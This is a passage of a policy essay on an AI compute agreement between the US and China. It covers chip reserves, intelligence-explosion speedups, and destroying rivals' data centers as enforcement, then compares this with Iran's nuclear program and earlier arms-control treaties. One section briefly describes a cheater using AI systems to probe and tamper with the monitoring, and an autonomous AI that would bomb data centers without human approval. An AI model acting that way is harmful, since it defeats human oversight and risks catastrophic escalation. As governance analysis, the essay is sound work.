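5. If the demands fail, or one side stops sharing information, the rival withholds its codes and moves to seize the data centers. The staff destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
6. The other side retaliates in the same way, which leaves both with only their cold storage.

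The authors expect this to restore the earlier balance because each side would lose what it had built since the deal and neither would capture the other's chips. They chose sites near the rival's territory for the same reason. If the sites were farther away, their owner might defend them, or the rival might decide attacking them was not worth it. Kokotajlo also wants to avoid China having to fire missiles at data centers outside Washington, which could start a world war.

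Scher and colleagues had considered similar measures but left them out of the MIRI draft. The host countries would have to agree, and they would gain the power to destroy the data centers. Kokotajlo thinks some country would agree to host them in return for money, jobs and influence over AI.

Only the hardware balance would return to its earlier state. Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods, so Chinese developers would catch up with American ones and stay caught up after the chips were gone. Everyone would also know about the algorithms that governments had banned. A cold storage reserve from 2029 would therefore be much more powerful in 2039, even with no added chips.

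### How likely is the deal to fail?

Plan A estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.7 percent a year, or 19 percent over the first three years.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, cites arms control as the clearest precedent. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, he notes, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. At a risk of 6.7 percent a year, one deal in eight would last 30 years and about the same share would fail within two, so both precedents fit the estimate, but they would also fit many others. The 50 percent figure is an informed guess, not a measured failure rate.

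The authors' estimate of secret computing power has a firmer basis, since it starts from chip sales and the size of data centers. Their median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, or 1 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. They think an American project could probably divert a similar share. Alexander reports that they expect investigators to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. Kokotajlo says about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers. In one example, China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and the authors calculate how much electricity the project would need and how fast it would progress.

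Today's records aren't good enough to find 98.5 percent of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5 percent of the 2025 stock to remain unaccounted for even after a closer search. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. The government might then want a deal but be unable to prove that it was complying.

Growth in the world's computing power would make a hidden stock harder to find. A stock of 1 million H100-equivalents would be 0.5 percent of the world total in 2029, but only 0.005 percent after the total had grown 100-fold, so inspectors would have to account for 99.995 percent of all computing power to rule out a secret project of that size. But a project of fixed size would fall further behind the legal projects as they grew. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing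 power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or is on course to do so, at about 20 percent, and therefore worries more about the deal breaking down.

### The "dry tinder" argument

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do the next round of research faster. The wood represents the computing power that builds up while the agreement is in force.

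Davidson takes his growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. Computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or 126-fold in total, which he rounds to 100. By 2040, one more year at that rate and six at a much slower one add another factor of about 80, which he also rounds to 100. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson therefore calculates a speedup of 25 times for 2033, after two tenfold increases, and 625 times for 2040, after four.

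His arithmetic is correct, but his results depend heavily on his assumptions. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if it would have taken a year at the start of the deal. The last column uses Gan's square-root rule instead. The first row uses the recent growth rate of the world's computing power, 3.3-fold a year.

| Growth in computing power | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | Square-root rule |
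|---|---|---|
| 36-fold (three years at the recent rate) | 30 days | 2 months |
| 100-fold (Plan A by 2033) | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000-fold (Plan A by 2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

The 2040 figures are very speculative. They assume the same rule holds over a 10,000-fold increase, although some experiments may take days no matter how many chips a developer has. The growth is also uncertain. A 100-fold increase from 200 million H100-equivalents would make 20 billion, which would need about 2,000 gigawatts even if chips became ten times as efficient as Blackwell. That is more than the generating capacity of the United States. Plan A assumes that an enormous industrial boom, driven by AI and robots, would supply this power, and without the boom there would be less dry tinder.

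The basic objection still holds despite these doubts, since every figure for 2033 is two months or less. Kokotajlo also accepts the objection, saying that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only about a month away in 2033.

Davidson adds that the banned algorithms are also dry tinder, because a cheater could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to start before the others. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster would change little. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one, the deal could create a new danger.

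### Would the victim destroy the chips?

Compute destruction would solve the problem only if governments noticed a violation in time, could act on it and chose to, and Davidson doubts all three. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, noticing it a few days late could make enforcement fail. A cheater might tamper with the monitoring, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses, and copy its best models elsewhere before it lost its data centers. It might also secretly disable the switches in its chips and fly in troops to defend its sites. Davidson suggests keeping the owner's armed forces away from the host country and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to attack the monitoring.

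Kokotajlo relies on publication to make detection fast. Companies would post logs from their research data centers as the work happened, so rivals and outside scientists could react at once instead of waiting for a monthly inspection. This is a good way to catch dangerous work that appears in the logs, but it is weaker against a cheater that falsifies them.

Davidson is most worried that the victim would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a state from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheater, because the victim would lose its own data centers in return, and most of the economy might depend on them by then. The victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, and the victim would then lose its own factories and robots too. A government unsure whether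 the danger was real might prefer to join the race.

The 80-to-8 reserve makes this worse for China. In 2040, the United States would have 1.75 times as much computing power as China in daily use, but ten times as much in cold storage. If either country responded to cheating by destroying both sides' newer chips, China would end up much further behind. The American threat to do so is therefore more credible than the Chinese one, and the arrangement would restrain China better than it restrained the United States.

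Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be very expensive, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. A government would accept that expense only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to take over the world. He concedes that governments might be "too chicken" to act if a new project seemed probably safe. But he thinks the risk would at least be lower than in today's race if the project didn't frighten them enough to stop it.

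That reply assumes that governments would hold back only because they judged the danger to be small. They might also hold back because the economic loss was certain while the danger was disputed, or because they couldn't agree within the two weeks they had to decide. Davidson's argument is stronger, but his remedy is alarming. He suggests that as computing power builds up, highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. It would also conflict with the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

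### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson would prefer to start by banning new data centers and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly, mainly because this choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy excess chips. He admits that better algorithms could leak to covert projects and that the resulting models might be harder to understand.

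Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers more chips, mainly because he thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, also favors heavy limits on the supply of chips and thinks they might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

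A hardware freeze would make ordinary hedging much more important. Kokotajlo explains that a freeze makes a later race slower because the parties would first have to build new data centers. A party could avoid that wait by reserving power, building shells, storing chips and keeping a team on standby. Negotiators who chose a freeze would therefore need to limit these preparations, or at least require parties to declare them.

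### Who settles disputes?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A explains how governments would monitor and destroy each other's computing power but not how they would settle disagreements before resorting to destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The essay argues that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without such rules. It also suggests that the omission is probably deliberate, because the United States and China would each reject rules that suited the other.

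One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation.

The critic was not persuaded. Radar can show that missiles are coming, but the warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also use its power to destroy data centers for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centers. China, in turn, might fear that an unstable American president would trigger it.

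The objection shows that Plan A is incomplete, but other drafts have not solved the problem either. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block a decision, so a serious dispute between them could end in deadlock. The codes in Plan A's chips might offer a partial solution that doesn't depend on a vote. If a government could withhold them from one data center for a week, it would have a response stronger than a complaint and far less drastic than destroying everything. The parties would need to agree beforehand on when such a pause was allowed, so that it did not set off full retaliation.

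### How a declared reserve differs from a hidden hedge

The table compares both parts of Plan A with a hedge that a party keeps to itself, such as an undeclared warehouse of chips.

| | Cold storage | Newer computing power under Plan A | Undeclared hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows its size | All parties | All parties | Its owner, and perhaps foreign spies |
| Who can destroy it | Nobody, under the agreed arrangement | The rival, and probably the host country | Nobody, until someone finds it |
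| Whom the ratio favors | The United States, 10 to 1 over China | The United States, 1.75 to 1 over China in 2040 | Whoever prepared most |
| If the deal fails | It survives | Both sides lose it | It survives if it stays hidden |

A declared reserve would spare governments from guessing what a rival had kept and preparing for the worst. It would also make some cheating easier to recognize, because any large undeclared stock of idle chips would be a violation. Both sides' chips would age together, so the ratio between their reserves would stay the same even as those reserves became a tiny part of the world's total compute.

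However, the parties would have to agree on a ratio, and pre-deal holdings are a contentious basis for one. The proposed American lead of ten to one is larger than today's lead of about seven to one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, while Washington would resist one that let China catch up. Plan A does some of both, since China catches up while the deal lasts but loses most of its hardware gains if the deal fails. This gives China a strong reason to keep the deal going, but also a reason to hide a second reserve. A ratio based on what each side owned when the deal began would also invite the same rush to buy chips as a production freeze announced in advance.

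The ratio would also describe the balance only on the first day after a breakdown. After that, the balance would depend on who could build faster. Davidson worries that China's industrial strength, combined with the algorithms it had learned during the deal, could let it overtake the United States. Spare substations, empty data halls and experienced engineers would give a party an advantage not measured by counting the chips in cold storage.

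## How can outsiders judge intent from capability?

Even if a party declares every chip it owns, the others may wonder why it keeps an empty data hall connected to the grid. Intelligence agencies and inspectors have faced a similar problem in Iran for more than 20 years. Iran's enrichment plants could serve civilian or military purposes, so they could not tell from the plants alone what its leaders wanted. The agencies and inspectors looked for other evidence and often disagreed about what it meant.

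### The 2007 estimate

*The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA, describes a 1974 forecast by American analysts that Iran would surely seek nuclear weapons if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had developed them. The forecast became useless when a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979.

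In August 2002, an Iranian dissident group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and inspectors soon reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. By 2005, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

US intelligence agencies revised their view of Iran in a November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping the option open, but they did not know whether it currently intended to build a weapon.

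A footnote defined the "program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, which excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian and resumed in 2006. Iran had therefore stopped the work that was hardest to explain as peaceful and returned to the work that would take longest in a breakout. A hedger would do the same, but so would a country that had given up on weapons and wanted reactor fuel.

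The agencies' view of Iran's capability hardly changed between the two estimates. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to mid-2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, although the State Department's analysts doubted it could do so before 2013. But the evidence about intent had changed. New intelligence arrived in the first half of 2007, and the officials in charge delayed the estimate while analysts checked whether Iran had planted the intelligence. The final version had 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative explanations.

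The agencies still disagreed about how much the new intelligence proved. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had stopped the program in 2003 but thought it had since resumed. Critics asked how long the United States would take to notice a restart if it had taken four years to notice the halt.

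Analysts also disagreed about why Iran had stopped. The estimate attributed the halt mainly to the international pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's secret work. Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. More diplomatic pressure might prolong the halt if such pressure had caused it, but if Iran stopped because it feared invasion, it might resume once American troops were tied down in Iraq.

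President George W. Bush released the main judgments in December 2007, and the opening clause about the halt drew far more attention than the rest. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush saw support for new sanctions fade in Europe, Russia and China. Many readers had mistaken a finding about intent for one about capability. Treverton thinks the agencies should have warned at the top that the estimate was not about civilian enrichment, because the supply of bomb material would determine how fast Iran could build a weapon. He adds that the finding held up and that senior intelligence officials repeated it through early 2012.

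### What inspectors concluded in 2015

The IAEA completed its own study of Iran's past weapons work in December 2015, as part of the diplomacy around that year's nuclear deal. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, that some work had continued afterward without coordination, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency considered each piece of evidence on its own and also how well the pieces fitted together over time.

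Some of the strongest evidence of Iran's intent concerned how the work was organized. Inspectors had information that it began in the late 1980s and that by the early 2000s a scientist named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was leading it. When the work stopped in late 2003, the staff recorded it fully, then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Fakhrizadeh later founded a new defense research organization. Keeping complete records and employing the leading scientist would help a state that wanted to resume the work, but governments also keep records out of habit and find new jobs for senior scientists. Iran denied that any coordinated program had existed, though it confirmed much of the information about the organizations.

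The IAEA judged that Iran had made computer models of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009. Such models have no civilian use, but the calculations were fragmentary, and some of the related methods also apply to conventional explosives.

Concealment was harder to interpret. Iran had bought equipment, mostly for its fuel program, through companies that hid the final user. A state with a secret weapons program might do this, but so might one with no interest in weapons, because sanctions made ordinary purchases difficult. The evidence from Parchin, a military site that inspectors wanted to examine, was more damaging. Satellite images and samples did not support Iran's explanation of a building there, and extensive work at the site from February 2012 seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

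### How a short breakout time came to be treated as intent

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a standard based on capability rather than intent. It limited enrichment so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Other governments would then have time to respond, whatever Iran's leaders intended.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and close to the 90 percent used in weapons. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Enrichment to 60 percent was some evidence of intent, because Iran had little civilian need for it. But Iran's leaders could also have wanted it as a bargaining chip or a more effective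 hedge.

In a July 2024 report to Congress, American intelligence agencies dropped their earlier statement that Iran was not carrying out the main activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device. They wrote instead that Iran had done things that "better position it to produce a nuclear device, if it chooses to do so." Many observers took the change as a warning. The new phrase was almost the same as one that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had used in January 2012, which Treverton reproduces. The omission was more significant, since the agencies no longer ruled out some preparatory work. In a later report that year, they stated plainly that Iran was not building a weapon.

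Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, repeated that judgment to Congress in March 2025. She added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In the same testimony, however, she called Iran's stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

Political leaders drew a different conclusion when Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited the size of Iran's uranium stock and claimed that the country had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons. Donald Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony and said Iran had been very close to having a bomb. His press secretary said Iran had everything it needed and could finish a weapon within a couple of weeks of an order from Khamenei. CNN reported that US analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a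 weapon and deliver it to a target. The estimates differed partly because some covered only finishing a weapon while the analysts' also covered delivering it, but none of them showed that Khamenei had given the order. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

Netanyahu's claim about new steps was at least about intent, although Israel did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check it. The other argument was that Iran was about to build a bomb because its breakout time was a matter of weeks. A short breakout time can be a good reason to act without proof of intent, since the proof might come too late. But a government that acts for this reason should describe the danger as a risk it considers intolerable, because a short breakout time does not show that the other side has decided to build a bomb.

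### What is known after the strikes

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The strikes also ended most inspections. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Associated Press' *UN watchdog unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium* reports that Grossi said this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that it did not mean Iran had a bomb.

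On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported that Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged site at least once since the strikes, except for a power plant under construction. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran told the agency threats and attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable and impractical. A new war began on February 28, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities.

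Three months of war did not greatly change the agency's overall assessment, according to Shafaq News. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that in June the IAEA still could not provide any information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

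The latest report, from November 13, describes little improvement. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It was especially concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

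Outsiders therefore know less about Iran's capability than they did before the strikes, even though its known plants are in ruins. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling." A state hiding material for a bomb would be expected to refuse to cooperate with inspectors, and so would a state that fears they will reveal where its remaining material is and that attackers will then bomb it. The NPT obliges Iran to cooperate either way, but its refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons program now than it would have been before any attack.

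Reports about Iran's intentions have become more alarming. In June 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that Western officials saw a greater risk of a secret weapons effort than before the first strikes. In July, Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that, according to US intelligence, the new supreme leader wants a warhead that fits on a long-range missile. If this is right, it is a major change from March 2025, because it concerns what the leadership wants rather than what its factories can do. But Iran denies seeking a bomb, outsiders cannot examine the assessments in either article, and a leader who wants a warhead may not have ordered one.

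| Evidence from Iran | Value for judging capability | Value for judging intent |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants and uranium stock | High | Low for reactor-grade fuel, higher at 60 percent |
| Orders from the leadership | Low | High, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Scientists retained after 2003 | Moderate | Moderate, since they could also do other defense work |
| Concealment | Low | Moderate, since sanctions and fear of attack also encourage it |
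| Computer models of a weapon | Low, since the work was fragmentary | High when part of a coordinated effort |

### Signs of a computing hedge

Breakout time would be an even worse guide to intent under a compute agreement. A party that ran a 1-gigawatt site for ordinary customers could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within an hour of expelling the inspectors. Such parties could not meet a one-year standard like the one in the Iran deal without giving up most of their chips. If others treated a short breakout time as proof of intent, they would have to accuse every major computing power, including themselves.

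A sign is more useful if hedgers show it much more often than innocent states do. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the share of hedgers that show the sign divided by the share of other states that show it. A ratio of 1 means the sign doesn't help distinguish hedgers from other states. Nobody has measured these ratios for data centers, so the ranking in the table is only rough.

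| Sign | How often an innocent state would show it | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle data center shell or unused grid connection | Often | Late power, a lost tenant or overbuilding |
| Chips in a warehouse | Often | No powered hall to put them in |
| Former training engineers working together | Sometimes | A weather center or permitted AI research |
| Public money for an idle site | Sometimes | Regional jobs, or reluctance to admit a mistake |
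| Secrecy about why a site is idle | Rarely | Commercial or military confidentiality |
| Stored chips matched to an idle powered hall | Rarely | A short delay in installation |
| Military staff at an idle civilian site | Rarely | Plans to use it for other defense work |
| A dated plan for a forbidden training run | Very rarely | Contingency planning that nobody has approved |

Matched chips are revealing because storing them makes little commercial sense. A company may lack chips or power, but one with both would normally connect them and start earning money. At a 1-gigawatt site, leaving both unused would cost about $2 billion a year in capital alone. Inspectors could check whether the stored racks suit the hall's wiring and cooling, and whether the owner also has the fast links needed for training. Installation takes months, but the innocent explanation would be much weaker if the chips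 were still in their crates two years later.

Secrecy is useful evidence of intent only if it is defined narrowly. Data center companies often hide a customer's name or buy land through a shell company. But an owner with an empty hall usually wants potential tenants to know about it. It is more unusual for the owner to refuse to reveal who pays to keep the hall empty, or why it turned tenants away.

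Secrecy does not prove that a state is hiding a weapons program. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs, and its long record of obstructing inspectors made the claim easy to believe. After the invasion, a presidential commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

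Military staffing and written plans come closest to the evidence that Foster's purpose test would require. Armed forces prepare for many events that their governments never intend to bring about, so a schedule held only by the military is weaker evidence than one that has a budget and a minister's signature. American analysts assessing Iran in 2025 likewise focused on whether Khamenei had authorized nuclear weapons work.

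### Combining two signs

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. One way to use it is to count imaginary cases, here with invented figures. Suppose that 10 percent of states are hedging. This is the prior, the estimate made before looking at the evidence. Suppose also that 80 percent of hedgers and 40 percent of other states have an idle powered shell, and that 50 percent of hedgers and 5 percent of other states show a second sign, such as secrecy about why the site is idle.

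| Out of 1,000 imaginary states | Hedgers | Others | Chance that such a state is hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those with an idle powered shell | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Those that also show the second sign | 40 | 18 | 69% |

The idle shell has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of hedging from 1:9 to 2:9. Most states with an idle shell would still be innocent, because innocent states are so much more common. The second sign has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds to 20:9. It is much stronger evidence than the shell, although only half of the hedgers show it.

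Finding no second sign also changes the estimate. Of the states with an idle shell, 40 hedgers and 342 others would not show the second sign, so the chance of hedging would fall back to about 10 percent. This assumes that observers looked hard enough to find the sign if it was there. An intelligence agency that had never investigated who was paying for the shell could not lower its estimate this way.

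The 69 percent figure assumes that the two signs are independent among innocent states, so that those with an idle shell are no more likely than the rest to be secretive. This might be wrong if many innocent idle shells stood on military land, because their owners could be secretive for reasons unrelated to training AI. If 25 percent of innocent states with an idle shell were secretive, the table's last row would have 90 innocent states instead of 18, and the chance of hedging would be only 31 percent. Adding military staff as a third sign would mislead analysts further, since the site's location could explain both the staff and the secrecy.

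Hedgers can also learn which signs attract attention. If they hid the second sign so that only 20 percent of them still showed it, the chance that a state showing both signs was hedging would be 47 percent. Publishing a list of suspicious signs would therefore make the list less useful, though some signs would be hard to avoid. For example, a hedger could move its officers out of the building more easily than it could do without chips that fit.

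Governments that agree on all this evidence could still reach opposite conclusions if their priors differ. After seeing the two signs, a government with a prior of 1 percent would put the chance of hedging at 17 percent, while one with a prior of 30 percent would put it at 90 percent. Israel and the United States may have disagreed about Iran partly for this reason, although they also had different intelligence. In talks over a compute agreement, rivals could at least state their priors and likelihood ratios separately. They might then find that they interpret the evidence from the data center the same way and that their dispute is about how far to trust the government that owns it.

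Breakout is less likely than the 69 percent chance of hedging, since many hedgers would never break out. A 69 percent chance of hedging would justify asking the owner for an explanation or requesting an inspection, but it would fall far short of the evidence of imminent intent that the MIRI draft requires before sabotage.

### What satellites and records can find

Observers first have to find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well satellites, electricity records and other sources could reveal hidden AI chips. They conclude that observers could find most data centers with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect.

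| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin, though. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above that size in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

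Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centers use a lot of power at a steady rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But the estimate probably misses some sites, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. Below 10 megawatts, utility bills are little help because too many ordinary customers fall in the same range.

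Small sites matter if the limit on training is low. A thousand H100s could break the limit in the MIRI draft without being detected by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not fully rule out even larger clusters, of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, if they were deliberately hidden, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

An idle site uses little electricity and gives off little heat, so a search for steady power use or infrared hot spots would miss it. Its substation and cooling equipment would still be visible from above. Once observers had found the site, the lack of heat would help confirm that it was idle, and the utility could compare the power reserved for it with the power it used. A bare shell without cooling equipment would be harder to tell from a warehouse. Stored chips would leave no power or heat signature, so observers would have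 to find them through sales records, shipping documents or witnesses.

The most visible hedges are among the least informative about intent. A satellite could find an empty gigawatt-scale data center shell, but half the innocent states in a building boom might have one. Evidence about who ordered it kept empty would have to come from contracts, budgets and employees. Inspectors could ask the utility who pays for the unused connection, and ask the owner for its advertisements to tenants and the offers it had refused. An innocent company would already have most of these papers, while a hedger would have to forge them and persuade other companies to support the story. Refusing to show them would count against the owner, though less if it had trade secrets to protect or feared that a rival would use them to choose targets.

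## How have treaties limited dormant capacity?

Because intent is hard to prove, several arms control treaties have limited dormant capacity regardless of what its owner meant to do with it. Their rules worked best on capacity that was slow to build and easy to see. States often hedged by keeping capacity that the treaties did not cover.

### Ships built for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Its drafters knew that a navy could arm civilian ships in wartime, so Article XIV banned peacetime preparations for turning merchant ships into warships, except for stiffening decks to carry guns of up to six-inch calibre (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

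Japan's navy instead began building two submarine tenders, in December 1934 and June 1935, that shipyards could later turn into tankers or small aircraft carriers. Article XIV did not apply because the tenders weren't merchant ships. The treaty's limits were still in force when work began on both ships, because Japan's withdrawal, announced on December 29, 1934, took effect only at the end of 1936. According to MacDonald (1962), in *Evolution of Aircraft Carriers*, each conversion took about a year. A small carrier that Japan had built from scratch took about four.

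Once free of the treaty, Japan's navy paid 60 percent of the cost of two fast ocean liners. In return, the owners accepted stronger decks, more height between them and room for aircraft elevators, features that would probably have violated Article XIV a few years earlier. The navy bought both liners in February 1941 and had them in service as carriers by the end of July 1942. MacDonald reports that Japan also cheated outright, listing two other carriers at 10,050 tons each when they displaced about 18,000.

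The treaty was stricter about surplus battleships. Within six months, owners had to remove each ship's guns, aiming equipment and either its side armor or its engines. Within 18 months, they generally had to sink the ship or break it up.

Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest historical match to a limit on empty data centers. It froze fortifications and naval bases, including repair facilities, on many Pacific islands, because a fleet cannot fight for long far from a base. But the freeze exempted Hawaii, and its boundary for British territory left out Singapore, where Britain later built a large base. Japan's official reasons for demanding a bigger navy in 1935, quoted by MacDonald, included the ports in Hawaii and Singapore. A compute agreement that froze construction only in certain regions could cause similar resentment.

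### Radars that took years to build

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against missiles. Such a defense needs interceptors and large radars to guide them. A government could build interceptors fairly quickly and hide them, but a large radar takes years to build and is visible from space. In the 1980s, American officials all agreed that the treaty's limits on large radars were essential because construction of an illegal one would give years of warning, according to a document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

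The treaty set a numerical limit on large radars, based on their power and antenna area, with exceptions for purposes such as tracking satellites. It allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be poorly placed to guide a defense of the interior. It also banned launchers that could reload quickly, according to a summary by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Without such launchers, a stock of spare interceptors was less useful.

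In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. It faced northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. According to a government report quoted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, American officials worried that such radars could become the base for a nationwide missile defense.

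In an internal note of December 24, the Soviet defense official Vitaly Katayev (1986) acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Another Soviet paper, *On the Krasnoyarsk Radar*, complained that the United States demanded dismantling while it built large radars in Greenland and Britain. The United States said it was modernizing stations older than the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted the breach in 1989 and gave up the radar, which never operated.

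The rule therefore gave the intended warning, although the dispute took six years to settle. But the radar was probably not a hedge. Its designers had proposed two lawful sites farther out. The defense ministry overruled them to save money, since one inland station could do the work of two and had a railway and power nearby. The siting rule was useful because the United States could show a violation from the radar's location and direction alone, without knowing the ministry's reasons.

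### Staying ready to test

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it did not limit preparations to resume them. The United States had recently learned that being unprepared could delay testing by months. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly ended a pause in testing that had lasted almost three years. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

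The American military chiefs therefore supported the treaty on four conditions, known as safeguards. The government would keep testing underground, maintain modern laboratories that could keep good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting foreign tests. This open hedging helped win over the Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19.

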